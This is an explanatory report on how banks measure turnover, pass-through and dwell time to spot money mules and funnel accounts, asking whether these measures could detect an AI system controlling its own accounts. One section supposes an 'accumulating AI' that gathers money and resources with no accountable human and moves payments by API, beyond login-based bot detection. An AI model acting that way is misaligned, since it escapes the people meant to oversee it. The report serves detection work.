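# Turnover, Pass-Through and Dwell Time as Signs of Automated Control of Financial Accounts

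## Money mules, funnel accounts and why banks watch for speed

Turnover compares the money leaving an account with its usual balance. Pass-through means that money comes in and nearly the same amount goes out soon afterwards, and dwell time is how long the money stays in between. Banks watch for all three, under various names, mainly because money launderers tend to move funds through accounts quickly. Investigators could in principle apply the same measures to an AI system that runs its own finances, but whether that would work depends a good deal on what banks designed the measures to catch.

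### What a money mule does

A money mule is a person whose account receives criminal money and passes it on, knowingly or not. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, describes the mule's part in authorised push payment fraud, where a fraudster tricks someone into paying what looks like a genuine payee. UK losses from this kind of fraud came to over £450 million in 2024.

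The fraud usually starts outside the banking system, on social media, a dating site or the phone. Once persuaded, the victim sends money to the mule's account. In 96% of the 2024 cases, it went through Faster Payments, the British system that moves up to £1 million between bank accounts almost at once. The mule, or whoever controls the account, then sends the money on to another bank, a remittance company or a crypto exchange, or withdraws it from a cash machine. The next account may belong to another mule, who does the same. Moving criminal money through intermediate accounts to hide where it came from is called layering. Some of the money is not passed on, because the mule may keep a fee, and mules' card records also show a lot of spending on food, drink and taxis.

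Some mules answer fake job advertisements, and some act under coercion, including victims of human trafficking. Others are romance scam victims whom the fraudster has persuaded to pass money along. The account holder may therefore have no idea what the account is being used for.

### Why the money has to move

While stolen money is still in the mule's account, the bank can freeze and return it. But the bank often learns of the fraud from the victim, who may take hours or days to notice it. Each transfer in the meantime puts another institution, and perhaps another country, between the victim and the money. Operational experience collected in FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group's *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023) suggests that intervention works best within 24 to 72 hours of the fraud. (FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, sets the international standards against money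 laundering; the Egmont Group links national financial intelligence units.) Even so, only 4% of scam victims worldwide recover their losses, according to FATF's *Toolkit to detect, prevent and disrupt fraud*.

Money usually leaves a mule's account quickly. Westmore and Owen report that it sometimes stays for no more than 15 minutes. Lloyds Bank gave them anonymised records of £7.2 million leaving the accounts of known mules between 17 June and 11 August 2024. By value, nearly 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, a further 25% left within the hour, and about a third took between an hour and a day to leave. Less than 15% remained after 24 hours.

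These figures come from one bank over eight weeks, and Lloyds Banking Group paid for the research. Westmore and Owen acknowledge the risk of bias from a single source, and they checked the data where they could against published work and eight interviews, none of them with Lloyds staff. The sample also includes only mules the bank had already identified. If the bank found some of them by watching for fast money, mules who leave the money in the account for a fortnight are less likely to be included, and the sample will make mules look faster than they are. The figures also don't cover honest customers, many of whom see their money leave quickly when a salary arrives and the rent and loan payments go out the same morning. A bank would need the same figures for honest customers to know how suspicious a fifteen-minute exit is.

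In the Lloyds data, Faster Payments carried only 57% of the money out of mule accounts. Nearly a fifth left by debit card, in payments averaging £107, and a tenth left as cash, so a measure that counted only bank transfers would miss a large part of the outflow. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. An older account gives the bank a long record of ordinary behaviour to compare with, but a few hundred pounds may not look odd against that record.

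### Funnel accounts

The usual American definition of a funnel account comes from *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014), published by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. It describes an individual or business account in one area that receives multiple cash deposits, often below the threshold at which a bank must report cash, and from which the funds are withdrawn in a different area "with little time elapsing between the deposits and withdrawals". Speed is only one part of this definition, and FinCEN gives no figure for it.

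In the scheme FinCEN describes, several people deposit the proceeds of drug sales into one account at branches in different states, keeping each deposit under $10,000. In the older version, someone then withdraws the cash and hands it to the traffickers. In the version that worried FinCEN in 2014, an intermediary uses the account to buy goods, ships them abroad and sells them there, so the traffickers end up with local currency and a plausible explanation of where it came from. FinCEN's example is a produce company in Southern California whose account receives small cash deposits in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. Payments from such an account might go to a textile manufacturer in China.

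Money mules and funnel accounts overlap, since criminals sometimes pay students, itinerant workers or unemployed people to open funnel accounts. A mule's account may show one payment in and one payment out, while a funnel account shows many small deposits and fewer, larger withdrawals made some distance away. The intermediary also waits for a number of deposits to arrive before spending anything, so the earliest deposits stay in the account longer than the last ones. A rule that requires each deposit to leave within an hour before flagging an account would miss this kind of funnel account, but a rule covering the whole week would probably catch it.

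### What the official red flags say about speed

In banking, a red flag is a pattern that should make a bank look more closely. FinCEN publishes lists of red flags for particular crimes. Examples appear in the funnel-account advisory, in *Guidance on Recognizing Activity that May be Associated with Human Smuggling* (2014), and in *Advisory on the Use of Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2025), which covers networks that launder cash for Mexican drug cartels. The broadest list is *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US bank regulators. It is an appendix to the manual that US bank examiners use. The table lists the flags that concern fast movement of money and whether the activity suits the customer.

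| List | Fast movement | Fit with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, May 2014 | Little time between deposit and withdrawal | Payments unrelated to the stated business |
| FinCEN, September 2014 | Withdrawal on the same day; "rapid turnover of funds" | Deposits well above those of peers in similar work |
| FinCEN, August 2025 | Many transfers in and many out; no times | Student, retiree or housewife with unexplained wealth |
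| FFIEC manual | Small deposits wired on "almost immediately" | Activity out of line with occupation or known income |
| FATF, Interpol and Egmont Group, 2023 | Rapid or immediate withdrawals that empty the account | Large, frequent transactions that do not suit the holder's economic profile |

These lists contain very few numbers. Their dollar figures, chiefly $3,000 and $10,000, are thresholds for record-keeping and cash reporting. The closest they come to a time limit is "same day". No list sets a ratio of money out to money in, or specifies how much faster than normal a movement must be to count as "rapid".

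None of the official lists has a flag for low daily balances either, which is a little surprising, since an account that someone keeps emptying will usually have a low balance. Verafin, which sells monitoring software to banks, includes such a flag in its *12 red flags for funnel accounts used to launder money* (2015). It lists accounts with high total deposits and low balances, and separately those where the money goes out at once or within one to two days. Turnover has the average balance in its denominator, so this trade list comes closer to that measure than any of the regulators' lists.

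The guidance is vague about speed for several reasons. FinCEN and the FFIEC both insist that no single flag proves a crime, and what counts as rapid for a pensioner may be routine for a wholesaler. Launderers could also use a published limit to avoid detection. The $10,000 cash reporting threshold is public, and the depositors in FinCEN's funnel accounts stay under it.

FinCEN's August 2025 advisory gives more weight to whether transactions fit the customer than to how fast money moves. It warns that mules often give their occupation as student, housewife, retired or labourer when they open an account, then receive sums that those occupations don't explain. Many of its flags apply "especially" to Chinese nationals, so they mix a customer's identity with the customer's behaviour. Banks' reports show a similar balance between customer fit and speed. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*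 analyses 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024, covering about $312 billion of suspicious activity. The most common type involved large cash deposits by people with low-wage jobs or no verifiable source of income, and a third of the reports mentioned cash deposits. Some reports also described fast movement, including cash deposits that funded wires on the same day and money transfers in and out over a short time. About 20,000 reports referred to supposed students, some of whom may lend their accounts to launderers for a fee. The reports record suspicions rather than convictions, and FinCEN selected them by keyword and Chinese passport, so the proportions may not hold for launderers in general.

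### From alert to report

A red flag has no effect until a bank turns it into a rule or a model. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes how American banks do this under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Simpler systems use rules. A hypothetical rule might raise an alert on any personal account that takes in more than $5,000 in a week and sends out more than 90% of it within two days. The bank's management sets these thresholds, and the FFIEC expects it to document them, explain why they suit the bank's risks and test them periodically. Two banks can therefore treat the same account differently and both satisfy their examiners.

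Other systems adapt by comparing an account with its own past or with a peer group of similar customers. Peer comparison provides a standard for judging what counts as "rapid". If most students at a bank keep part of their money for weeks, a student account that empties within an hour of every deposit stands out, while the same pattern would be unremarkable in a payroll company's account. The FFIEC warns against relying on an account's own history alone, because an account can behave consistently and still be unusual for its type. Its example is a cheque-cashing business, which would be expected to withdraw cash to pay its customers. If one steadily deposits large sums of cash instead, the deposits fit its own history but are unusual among cheque cashers. Peer comparison depends on choosing a suitable group, and there may not be one for a new kind of customer.

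An alert goes to an analyst, who looks at what the bank knows about the customer's occupation, expected account activity, and sources of funds and wealth. FFIEC procedures direct examiners to the same information when they check a bank's work. Many alerts have an ordinary explanation, such as an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house. If the analyst finds none, the case goes to a person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, a decision the FFIEC calls "inherently subjective". The bank does not have to prove a crime. For possible money laundering, it is enough that the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect them.

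The bank then has 30 days to file its report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious. That is too slow to stop a mule who moves half the money within an hour, though the report helps investigators find accounts and networks afterwards. Stopping a payment requires an automatic hold because an analyst has no time to read a file, so an error in the rule that triggers the hold directly affects the customer.

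In its September 2014 guidance, FinCEN suggested reviewing a customer's whole relationship with the bank across several accounts, since one account alone can mislead. For example, if a customer moves every pay cheque into a savings account at the same bank, the first account looks like a conduit until it is viewed alongside the savings account. Even this wider review normally covers only accounts at one bank, unless other institutions share what they know.

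### A different kind of account holder

An accumulating AI is an AI system that earns money and reinvests it to gain more resources, with no accountable human directing it. It might sell services online and immediately spend the income on computing power or financial assets. Its paperwork could look ordinary, because the account would probably be in the name of a person or a company. FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group list one sign of automation, keystrokes or navigation fast enough to suggest a bot, but this sign comes from the login session and would be absent if software sent payments through a programming interface. The movement of the money seems harder to disguise. Software can act as soon as a payment arrives, at any hour, and an accumulating AI has little reason to leave cash idle, so its account might show short dwell times, high turnover and nearly as much money going out as coming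 in. A mule's account looks much the same, so measures designed to detect mules might also detect such a system. But a mule keeps at most a fee, while the AI still owns whatever it bought, and a lot of lawful software also moves money as soon as it arrives. It is therefore unclear whether measures that banks built to find accounts that pass money on can identify a system that accumulates it.

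## How fast money leaves an account

The official red flags use the word "rapid" without quantifying it, which turnover and dwell time can each do. In a simple account, either measure can be calculated from the other. But if part of the balance never moves, the two can imply very different speeds, and a mule with some savings may have much the same turnover as an ordinary household.

### Turnover and dwell time

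Turnover is the money that leaves an account in a period divided by the account's average balance over the same period. An account that pays out $3,000 in a month and holds $1,500 on average has a turnover of 2 for that month. A turnover figure is only meaningful with its period, because 2 a month is the same rate as 24 a year.

Dwell time is how long a unit of money stays in an account between arriving and leaving. Some units leave within minutes and others after weeks, so an account has a distribution of dwell times. The mean gives every unit of money the same weight, so a payment of 1,000 counts ten times as much as a payment of 100.

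Both ideas come from economics, where the velocity of money is the spending in a period divided by the stock of money. In *The Circulation of Money and Holding Time Distribution* (2003), Wang, Ding and Zhang defined the holding time of money as the interval between a person receiving it and paying it out, and showed that velocity depends on how these intervals vary. They had no records of real payments, so they tested this by simulating 2,500 people exchanging random amounts.

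Little's law, a result about queues, relates turnover to dwell time. Under this law, the average number of customers in a shop equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average stay. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that works equally well for money.

Take an account that is empty at the start and the end of a month. Count one money-day for each unit of money that spends a day in the account. One way to get the month's total is to add up the balance over time, which gives the average balance multiplied by the number of days. Another is to add up the stays of all the units, which gives the total paid out multiplied by the mean dwell time. Both methods count the same money-days, so:

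average balance × days in the period = total paid out × mean dwell time

Dividing both sides by the number of days gives:

average balance = daily outflow × mean dwell time

Since turnover is the total paid out divided by the average balance, it follows that:

turnover = days in the period ÷ mean dwell time

If money stays for 15 days on average, turnover over 30 days is 2. As Little points out, the result is exact for the period observed, and it doesn't require money to arrive at a steady rate or leave in any particular order. Money already in the account at the start counts as an extra arrival, and only its time within the period counts. This correction becomes small in a steady state, where money has long been coming in and going out at the same average rate, provided all of it eventually leaves.

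### Three accounts over 30 days

Suppose a household receives 3,000 at the start of the month and spends 100 a day. Its balance falls in a straight line from 3,000 to zero, so the average balance is 1,500 and the turnover is 2. Because the money leaves evenly over 30 days, the mean dwell time is 15 days.

A mule receives 3,000 ten times in a month and forwards each sum after three hours. The account holds 3,000 for 30 of the month's 720 hours and is empty the rest of the time. The average balance is therefore 125, and the turnover is 30,000 divided by 125, or 240.

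If the same mule also keeps 10,000 of untouched savings in the account, the average balance rises to 10,125 and turnover drops to just under 3. The criminal money moves as before, but the account's turnover now looks like the household's.

| Over 30 days | Household | Mule | Mule with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money out | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Average balance | 1,500 | 125 | 10,125 |
| Turnover | 2 | 240 | 2.96 |
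| Mean dwell time implied by turnover | 15 days | 3 hours | 10.1 days |
| Money out per hour | 4.17 | 41.67 | 41.67 |
| Number of payments out | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows matter because people who monitor payments also use "velocity" for the amount of money moved per hour and the number of transactions per hour, both of which differ from turnover. The mule sends out ten times as much money per hour as the household but makes only a third as many payments. A supermarket's account would far exceed both in amount and count but have an ordinary turnover. The mule's savings cut its turnover by a factor of 80 but don't affect the other two measures.

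A turnover of 240 means that the money leaving during the month was 240 times the average balance, not that the mule made 240 payments. A person who receives 3,000 once and forwards it three hours later also has a turnover of 240, because both the outflow and the average balance are a tenth of the mule's. Someone who passes a friend's share of a holiday bill on to the hotel could easily score that high. A bank that uses turnover therefore needs a separate minimum for the amount of money involved.

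### Which money left?

To measure dwell time directly, a bank has to match the money going out with money that came in earlier. Mattsson and Takes (2021) point out in *Trajectories through temporal networks* that electronic money, unlike banknotes, carries no unique identifiers. If an account contains 10,000 of savings and a new deposit of 3,000, and the owner pays out 3,000, the records don't show which money left, so the bank needs a rule to decide.

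Under first in, first out, the oldest money leaves first, and under last in, first out, the newest money does. Under proportional mixing, each payment takes the same fraction of every deposit still in the account.

The choice of rule doesn't change the dwell times for the household or the mule without savings, because their accounts never hold more than one deposit at a time. It does greatly affect the dwell times for the mule with savings. Suppose a deposit arrives every three days.

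Under first in, first out, the first three payments and a third of the fourth come from the savings, and newly arrived criminal money replaces them. From the fifth payment on, each payment consists of 2,000 that arrived about nine days earlier and 1,000 that arrived about twelve days earlier. The mean dwell time is about 10 days. Under last in, first out, every deposit leaves after three hours and the savings stay in the account.

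With proportional mixing, each payment takes 3,000 out of 13,000, or 23% of everything in the account. So 23% of a new deposit leaves after three hours, and the rest leaves in later payments. Half of the deposit is gone after about six days. In the long run, the mean dwell time is again about 10 days.

Under both first in, first out and proportional mixing, the original savings eventually leave, so Little's law applies to the whole balance and gives the same mean. Under last in, first out, 10,000 never leaves, so the law has to be applied to the moving money alone. That money has an average balance of 125 and an outflow of 1,000 a day, which gives a mean stay of three hours. Little shows that the law holds separately for different classes of items in the same queue.

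The choice of rule for matching withdrawals to deposits depends on what the measurement is for, because nothing about the account makes one rule correct. Mattsson (2019), in *Networks of monetary flow at native resolution*, used last in, first out on more than 300 million transaction records from a mobile money provider in East Africa. Under that rule, a user who deposits $100 and promptly pays a $100 bill appears as one quick payment, whatever the balance was beforehand. Mattsson considers proportional mixing more suitable for general studies that treat money as moving at random.

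Some cryptocurrencies avoid the problem because each payment must refer to the earlier payment whose coins it spends. In *MicroVelocity*, Campajola, D'Errico and Tessone (2022) used these references to measure holding times in four such currencies. For payment systems without such references, they suggest that last in, first out may make the most economic sense, since it excludes funds that are less active.

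Last in, first out also seems the better rule for finding mules, because a mule can't lengthen the measured dwell time by leaving savings in the account. But under this rule, an honest customer with years of savings who receives a salary in the morning and pays a credit card bill in the afternoon will also have a dwell time of a few hours. A bank could calculate dwell time under both rules. A large gap would show that the account combines a fast flow with an idle balance, which is true of many careful savers as well as the mule in the example.

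### Idle money in a Kenyan currency

Idle money distorts turnover in real payment systems as well as in the invented example of the mule's savings. Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes (2022), in *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money*, measured this effect in Sarafu, a digital currency that the nonprofit Grassroots Economics Foundation runs for poor communities in Kenya. People pay each other in Sarafu by mobile phone, and one unit is worth roughly one Kenyan shilling. The data cover about 400,000 transactions by about 40,000 users between 25 January 2020 and 15 June 2021. Users generally couldn't exchange Sarafu for shillings, so almost no money entered or left the system except when the foundation issued it or took it back. The data therefore show where users' money went more completely than most banks' records do.

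Mattsson and her co-authors used two methods to estimate how often Sarafu changed hands. The conventional method is to calculate turnover for the whole system. Users transferred about 302 million Sarafu over 72 weeks, and the average total balance was 13.55 million, so each unit changed hands an average of 0.31 times a week, or about once every three weeks.

The other method starts from dwell times. For every transfer, software applied proportional mixing to the sender's earlier receipts to calculate how long the money had been in the account. The average, weighted toward larger amounts, was 1.4 weeks. Its inverse is 0.70 transfers a week, more than twice the conventional figure.

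The two estimates differ because the conventional method divides by the whole balance, while the dwell-time method covers only money that somebody transferred. They would have agreed if all the money had been circulating in a steady state. At 0.70 transfers a week, 5.94 million Sarafu would have been enough for all the transfers in the data. That is 44% of the total, and Mattsson and colleagues describe the other 56% as effectively static. Their 2025 revision, retitled *Holding Periods*, puts the static share at 58%.

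These percentages don't count units that never moved. The active part, called the effective balance, is the weekly transfer volume multiplied by the mean holding time, and it can exceed the money that exists. In October 2020 it reached 10.6 million in Kinango Kwale, a rural area where the average total balance was 8.4 million. Many people there were spending Sarafu they had received long before, so the calculation for October included time from earlier months. An average over 72 weeks is less vulnerable to this distortion, but it could also affect a bank that calculates dwell times for a single week.

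On 19 October the foundation began taking back Sarafu, mainly from inactive accounts, and within two days it had removed 26.7% of the total balance. The removed money had sat in the same accounts for 25 weeks on average, and nearly 90% of it had never circulated. The operation affected 73% of accounts in Nairobi, but the people actively spending Sarafu there continued at about the same pace. Yet conventional turnover would rise by about 36% after such an operation even if nobody changed their behaviour, because the same transfers would be divided by a smaller balance.

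The turnover of a single account also depends partly on where its owner keeps idle money. If the mule in the example moves the 10,000 of savings to another bank, turnover rises from 3 to 240, although the criminal payments haven't changed. Moving the reserve would likewise raise the turnover of an AI system that spends most of its income at once but keeps some in the account for future bills.

The Sarafu method needs to be changed before it is applied to a single account. Much of the idle Sarafu was in rarely used accounts, which contributed few or no transfers to the estimate. The mule's savings are in the same account as the moving money, and proportional mixing blends the two. In the long run, it gives a mean dwell time of 10 days and no static share. Using last in, first out instead gives an effective balance of 125, and about 99% of the money in the account counts as static.

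A cruder correction is to subtract the lowest balance of the month before calculating turnover. The mule's account never falls below 10,000, so the average balance above that minimum is 125 and turnover returns to 240. A household with the same savings still has a turnover of 2. The mule could defeat this correction by taking the savings out for an hour, which would lower the minimum for the whole month, so it works better over periods of a day or a week.

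It isn't clear how often mules have savings in the accounts they use. Among the mobile money users that Mattsson and Takes studied, 21.7% of active users at some point kept at least 5% of what they received for more than 30 days, but very few kept larger amounts. Those were ordinary users of a service that mainly handles payments, and people probably keep more in a bank account. In the Lloyds data, about a fifth of mule accounts were more than five years old, so some may well have contained their owners' own money.

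The speed of honest spending also varied widely in Sarafu. Over the whole period, a unit changed hands about 1.4 times a week in Nairobi and once every three weeks in Kinango Kwale. In April 2020, the rate in Nairobi rose from below one transfer a week to above three, as pandemic restrictions cut incomes in the city's informal settlements and the Kenyan Red Cross promoted Sarafu there. A fixed limit set in February would have flagged many people who were buying food.

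### Which balance to average

Turnover also depends on how the bank measures the average balance. Many records contain only each day's closing balance, which is accurate enough for a household. If the household spends its 100 before the close each day, the closing balances average 1,450 instead of 1,500, and the calculated turnover is 2.07 instead of 2.

When turnover is calculated from closing balances, the result for a mule account can depend on the time of day the money moves. Suppose an account receives ten deposits of 3,000 in 30 days, and each stays for three hours. If the deposits arrive at noon and leave at three, the closing balance is zero every day, and turnover can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. A program that skips accounts with a zero balance would then miss some of the bank's fastest accounts. If the deposits arrive at 10.30 in the evening and leave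 at 1.30 in the morning, the closing balance is 3,000 on ten of the 30 days, so the average balance is 1,000 and turnover is 30.

The better method is a time-averaged balance, like the 125 in the example, which weights each balance by how long it lasted. For Sarafu, Mattsson and her co-authors computed the total balance every hour and averaged the results. Hourly readings would capture a three-hour stay, but they could miss money that arrives and leaves between them, and more than a quarter of the money that reached the Lloyds mules left within 15 minutes. A bank with the time of every transaction can calculate the average exactly. If its records show only dates, every stay that begins and ends on the same day appears to last zero days.

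Overdrafts also distort turnover. An account that is overdrawn for half the month may have an average balance close to or below zero, which makes its turnover enormous or negative. Treating negative balances as zero prevents negative turnover, but it makes customers who live on their overdraft appear to move money very quickly, so they need a different measure.

### Money that has not left yet

A dwell time is only complete once the money has left. Suppose a customer receives 3,000, spends 300 within an hour and keeps the other 2,700 for the rest of the month. If the bank looks only at money that has left, the mean dwell time is under an hour, and the customer seems to move money even faster than the mule. Turnover is the better guide here, because only 300 went out against an average balance of about 2,700, which gives a turnover of around 0.1. Dwell time was the better guide for the mule,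 whose savings kept turnover low even though other money left quickly.

Statisticians call the unfinished stays right-censored: the bank knows the 2,700 has stayed for at least 29 days but not how much longer it will stay. Campajola and colleagues had the same problem with cryptocurrencies and left it unsolved, because any solution would have needed assumptions they considered arbitrary. They also dropped holders whose coins never moved. They note that the problem gets worse towards the present, since recent money has had less time to leave. This makes it harder for a bank to measure the current week, which is usually the period it cares about most. The bank can still report how much of the money remains in the account.

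Another way to measure dwell time is to take the money in the account at a random moment and see how long it stays in total. This gives too long an answer, because money that stays longer is more likely to be there at that moment. The money the household spends has stayed for 15 days on average, but the money in its account at a random moment will have stayed for 20 days on average by the time the household spends it. Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their formula for velocity, which averages the inverse of the holding time over all the money that people hold. For the household, this gives one fifteenth per day, or the correct turnover of 2 over 30 days.

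A snapshot can also give turnover before the money leaves. *Velocity, Holding Time and Lifespan of Cryptocurrency in Transactions* (Zhang, Chegeni and Tessone, 2024) derives velocity from the value of the holding-time distribution at zero. This makes sense if holding time means how long the money has been there so far. In a steady state, money arrives as fast as it leaves, so the share of the balance that arrived within the last hour is also the share that leaves in an hour. The method gave reasonable estimates for the Cardano cryptocurrency in some cases. It wouldn't help with the mule's savings, because new arrivals would still be a small share of a large balance.

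### Why the mean is not enough

Mean dwell time can be misleading even when the records are complete. In Mattsson's East African data, cash that people deposited and later withdrew stayed in the account for a mean of 82.5 hours but a median of only 10.1 hours. For cash deposited and then used to pay a bill, the mean was 27 hours and the median about 16 minutes. Most of these users went to an agent with cash and paid the bill soon after, but a few left the money in the account for days or weeks, which raised the mean to about a hundred times the median.

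The Lloyds figures on mules have a similar distribution, with a median of under an hour and a mean that depends almost entirely on the money that leaves slowly. If 14% of the money stayed for ten days on average, the overall mean would be at least 33 hours. A bank looking for mean dwell times of a few hours would then miss a group of accounts that mostly emptied within an hour.

Long tails like these may arise because people save different fractions of their money. In *Dynamic Process of Money Transfer Models*, Wang and Ding simulated 1,000 people exchanging money at random. When everyone saved the same fraction, holding times followed an exponential distribution, in which money is equally likely to leave in the next hour however long it has been there. The mean describes such a distribution well. When people saved different fractions, holding times followed a power law, with many short stays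 and a few extremely long ones. This power law falls so slowly that its mean depends mostly on how long the simulation runs. In the model from *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (Mattsson, Cellerini and colleagues, 2026), the wide spread in transaction sizes similarly comes from differences in how readily people spend.

The same pattern appears in share ownership. In *How long do equity owners hang on to their stocks?*, Ødegaard (2017) followed all the owners in one stock market over 15 years. Half of the holding periods were shorter than nine months, and the longer owners had held a share, the less likely they were to sell it. Estimates based on turnover severely overstated how long people held their shares. The mule with savings is an extreme case of this error, because the dwell time estimated from turnover is 10 days for money that stays three hours.

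Speed also varies widely between accounts, and the fastest ones do not necessarily belong to launderers. In the four cryptocurrencies that Campajola and colleagues studied, fewer than five holders accounted for the vast majority of all velocity. They were probably exchanges and other intermediaries, although the method may have merged several companies into one. In East Africa, Mattsson found about 1,500 mobile money agents who appeared to be splitting deposits to collect extra commission from the provider. Most of that money left the accounts within a day. The agents seem to have been cheating the provider rather than moving criminal money, but many small deposits followed by a few larger withdrawals would look a lot like a funnel account.

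A bank can report what share of the money left within 15 minutes, an hour and a day, and what share is still there, instead of reporting a mean. Westmore and Owen present the Lloyds data in roughly this way. Under last in, first out, the figures for the mule with savings would be 30,000 that left within three hours of arriving and 10,000 that stayed all month. An analyst would learn much more from those two figures than from a mean of 10 days.

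## How much of what comes in goes out again

Turnover and dwell time measure how fast money moves. An account used as a conduit also passes on nearly everything it receives. A bank can check for this by comparing the total that leaves the account with the total that arrives.

### The ratio and the retained share

The outflow-to-inflow ratio is the money that leaves an account in a stated window divided by the money that arrives in the same window. A ratio of 1 means that as much left as arrived. The ratio falls below 1 when the owner lets money build up in the account and rises above 1 when the owner runs the balance down. It is undefined if nothing arrives.

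Idle savings don't affect the pass-through ratio, which is an advantage over turnover. The mule whose turnover dropped from 240 to 3 because of 10,000 in savings has a pass-through ratio of 1 with or without them.

Definitions of the ratio vary. Some systems divide money in by money out instead of the reverse, so a ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, while a ratio of 1 stays the same. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) describes Indian bank accounts week by week using the credit share, which is money in as a share of all the money that moved. A credit share of one half corresponds to a ratio of 1. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses an index of cash-in against cash-out as a stand-in for pass-through, alongside activity totals for the last hour, day and week. *MPOCryptoML* (2025), a method for finding laundering in cryptocurrency,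 gives each account one score for the imbalance between money in and money out and another for the time between them. Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check which amount is divided by which and what period the figures cover.

The retained share is the fraction of incoming money that the owner still holds at the end of the period, including money in other accounts and assets such as stocks. A household that spends all of a 3,000 salary has a ratio of 1 and a retained share of 0. A worker who puts the whole 3,000 into stocks also has a ratio of 1, but a retained share of 1. A mule who forwards 2,850 and keeps 150 as a fee has a ratio of 0.95 and a retained share of 0.05. Judged by the ratio alone, the mule looks slightly less like a conduit than the household or the worker.

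A bank can calculate the ratio from its own records, but the retained share depends on assets that the bank usually can't see and on how it values them. If the worker's shares rise in value to 3,300, counting them at cost keeps the retained share at 1, which seems right because the extra 300 never came into the account.

### How the window changes the answer

The closing balance of an account equals the opening balance plus money in minus money out. Rearranging this gives:

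outflow-to-inflow ratio = 1 − (change in balance ÷ money in)

An account that ends the period with the balance it started with therefore has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever happened in between. Over a long period, almost everyone's ratio is close to 1, because most people's balances grow by much less than they receive. Someone who receives 36,000 in a year and ends with a balance 500 higher has a ratio of 0.99.

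The table shows the ratio for the household that spends 100 a day from a 3,000 salary and the mule who forwards each 3,000 after three hours. It also includes a funnel account that receives 900 a day for six days and pays out all 5,400 on the sixth evening. Each window starts when the first money arrives.

| Window | Household | Mule | Funnel account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
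| 1 day | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over a month, the ratio doesn't distinguish the three accounts. Over a day, it clearly separates the mule account from the household account but doesn't identify the funnel account. Over an hour, the household account has a higher ratio than the mule account because the mule hasn't sent any money yet.

Seven days looks like the best window here only because the household's salary is monthly. A worker who receives 750 every Friday and spends it by the next Thursday also has a weekly ratio of 1. The window has to be short compared with the time between a customer's paydays, so no single window will suit every customer. Even one day can be too long. A customer who receives a salary of 3,000 and pays 2,000 in rent and loan repayments the same morning has a ratio of 0.67 for that day.

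The ratio also depends on when the window begins. If a mule receives money just before midnight and forwards it just after, the ratio is 0 for the first calendar day and undefined for the second, because nothing arrived that day. A window that starts with the deposit avoids this. Weekly boundaries probably cause the same problem. Ahmad and Deodhar plot 24 weeks of one confirmed mule's history, in which weeks of very fast movement alternate with weeks when money moved mainly in one direction. In some of those one-directional weeks, the ratio would have been well away from 1.

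### Matching payments in with payments out

A ratio of 1 over a short window still doesn't show that the same money went through the account. Suppose a café takes 3,000 in 200 card payments on a Saturday and pays its coffee supplier 3,000 that afternoon. The totals match, but the supplier payment doesn't resemble any of the card payments, and the café may have made it from last week's takings. A bank can rule out many such cases by looking for pairs of transfers, where a payment arrives and one of nearly the same size leaves soon afterwards.

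Climaco (2026), in *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs*, turns this idea into a precise search. An incoming and an outgoing transfer at the same account form a pair if they meet four conditions:

- Both are in the same asset, such as dollars or a particular cryptocurrency.
- The outgoing transfer comes after the incoming one, within a maximum time gap.
- The two amounts are similar enough.
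- Both amounts are at or above a minimum size.

The user of the method chooses the limits. For the third condition, the measure of similarity is:

similarity = 1 − (difference between the two amounts ÷ the larger amount)

If an account receives 10,000 and sends 9,950, the difference is 50 and the similarity is 0.995. That would meet a minimum of 0.99, but sending 9,850 would give 0.985, which is too low.

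The method uses each transfer only once. Without this rule, one deposit of 5,000 could pair with ten payments of 5,000, and an account that passed on one sum would appear to have passed on ten. With the rule, the program sometimes has to choose between pairings. In Climaco's example, an account receives 100 and 101 and later sends 100 and 101. The similarity of 100 and 101 is 1 − 1/101, or 0.9901, so with a limit of 0.99 either incoming transfer can pair with either outgoing one. Pairing equal amounts gives a total similarity of 2, and crossing them gives 1.9802. Both options produce two pairs, so the program pairs the equal amounts because their total is higher.

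However, the program first maximizes the number of pairs and uses similarity only to break ties. Suppose the account had received 100 and 101 and sent 101 and 102. Pairing 101 with 101 would be an exact match, but it would leave 100 and 102, whose similarity of 0.980 is too low. The program therefore pairs 100 with 101 and 101 with 102, which gives two pairs instead of one. It uses Edmonds' blossom algorithm, a standard procedure that is guaranteed to find the best set of pairs. An analyst can then check every pair against the four conditions, which is much harder with the output of a machine-learning model.

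A pair is only circumstantial evidence. Receiving and sending 5,000 could easily be a coincidence, and receiving and sending exactly 4,317.26 is unlikely to be one, but both pairs have a similarity of 1. Choosing the largest possible number of pairs also makes chance matches more likely at a busy account with many similar payments. The conditions allow the sender and the final recipient to be the same, so prompt refunds and money circling between a few AI agents' wallets would both count as pass-through.

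### A search on Ethereum

Climaco tried the method on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose full transfer record anyone can download. Its accounts are called addresses, and one person can create any number of them. The search started from an address on the US Treasury's sanctions list and followed transfers outward for four steps, using records from 6 August 2022 to 1 April 2023. It covered ether, Ethereum's own currency, and leading stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Climaco didn't continue the search through very busy addresses or known infrastructure such as major exchange wallets, although these could still appear as senders and receivers. The resulting network had 11,978 addresses and 49,921 transfers, nearly 90% of them in the stablecoin USDT.

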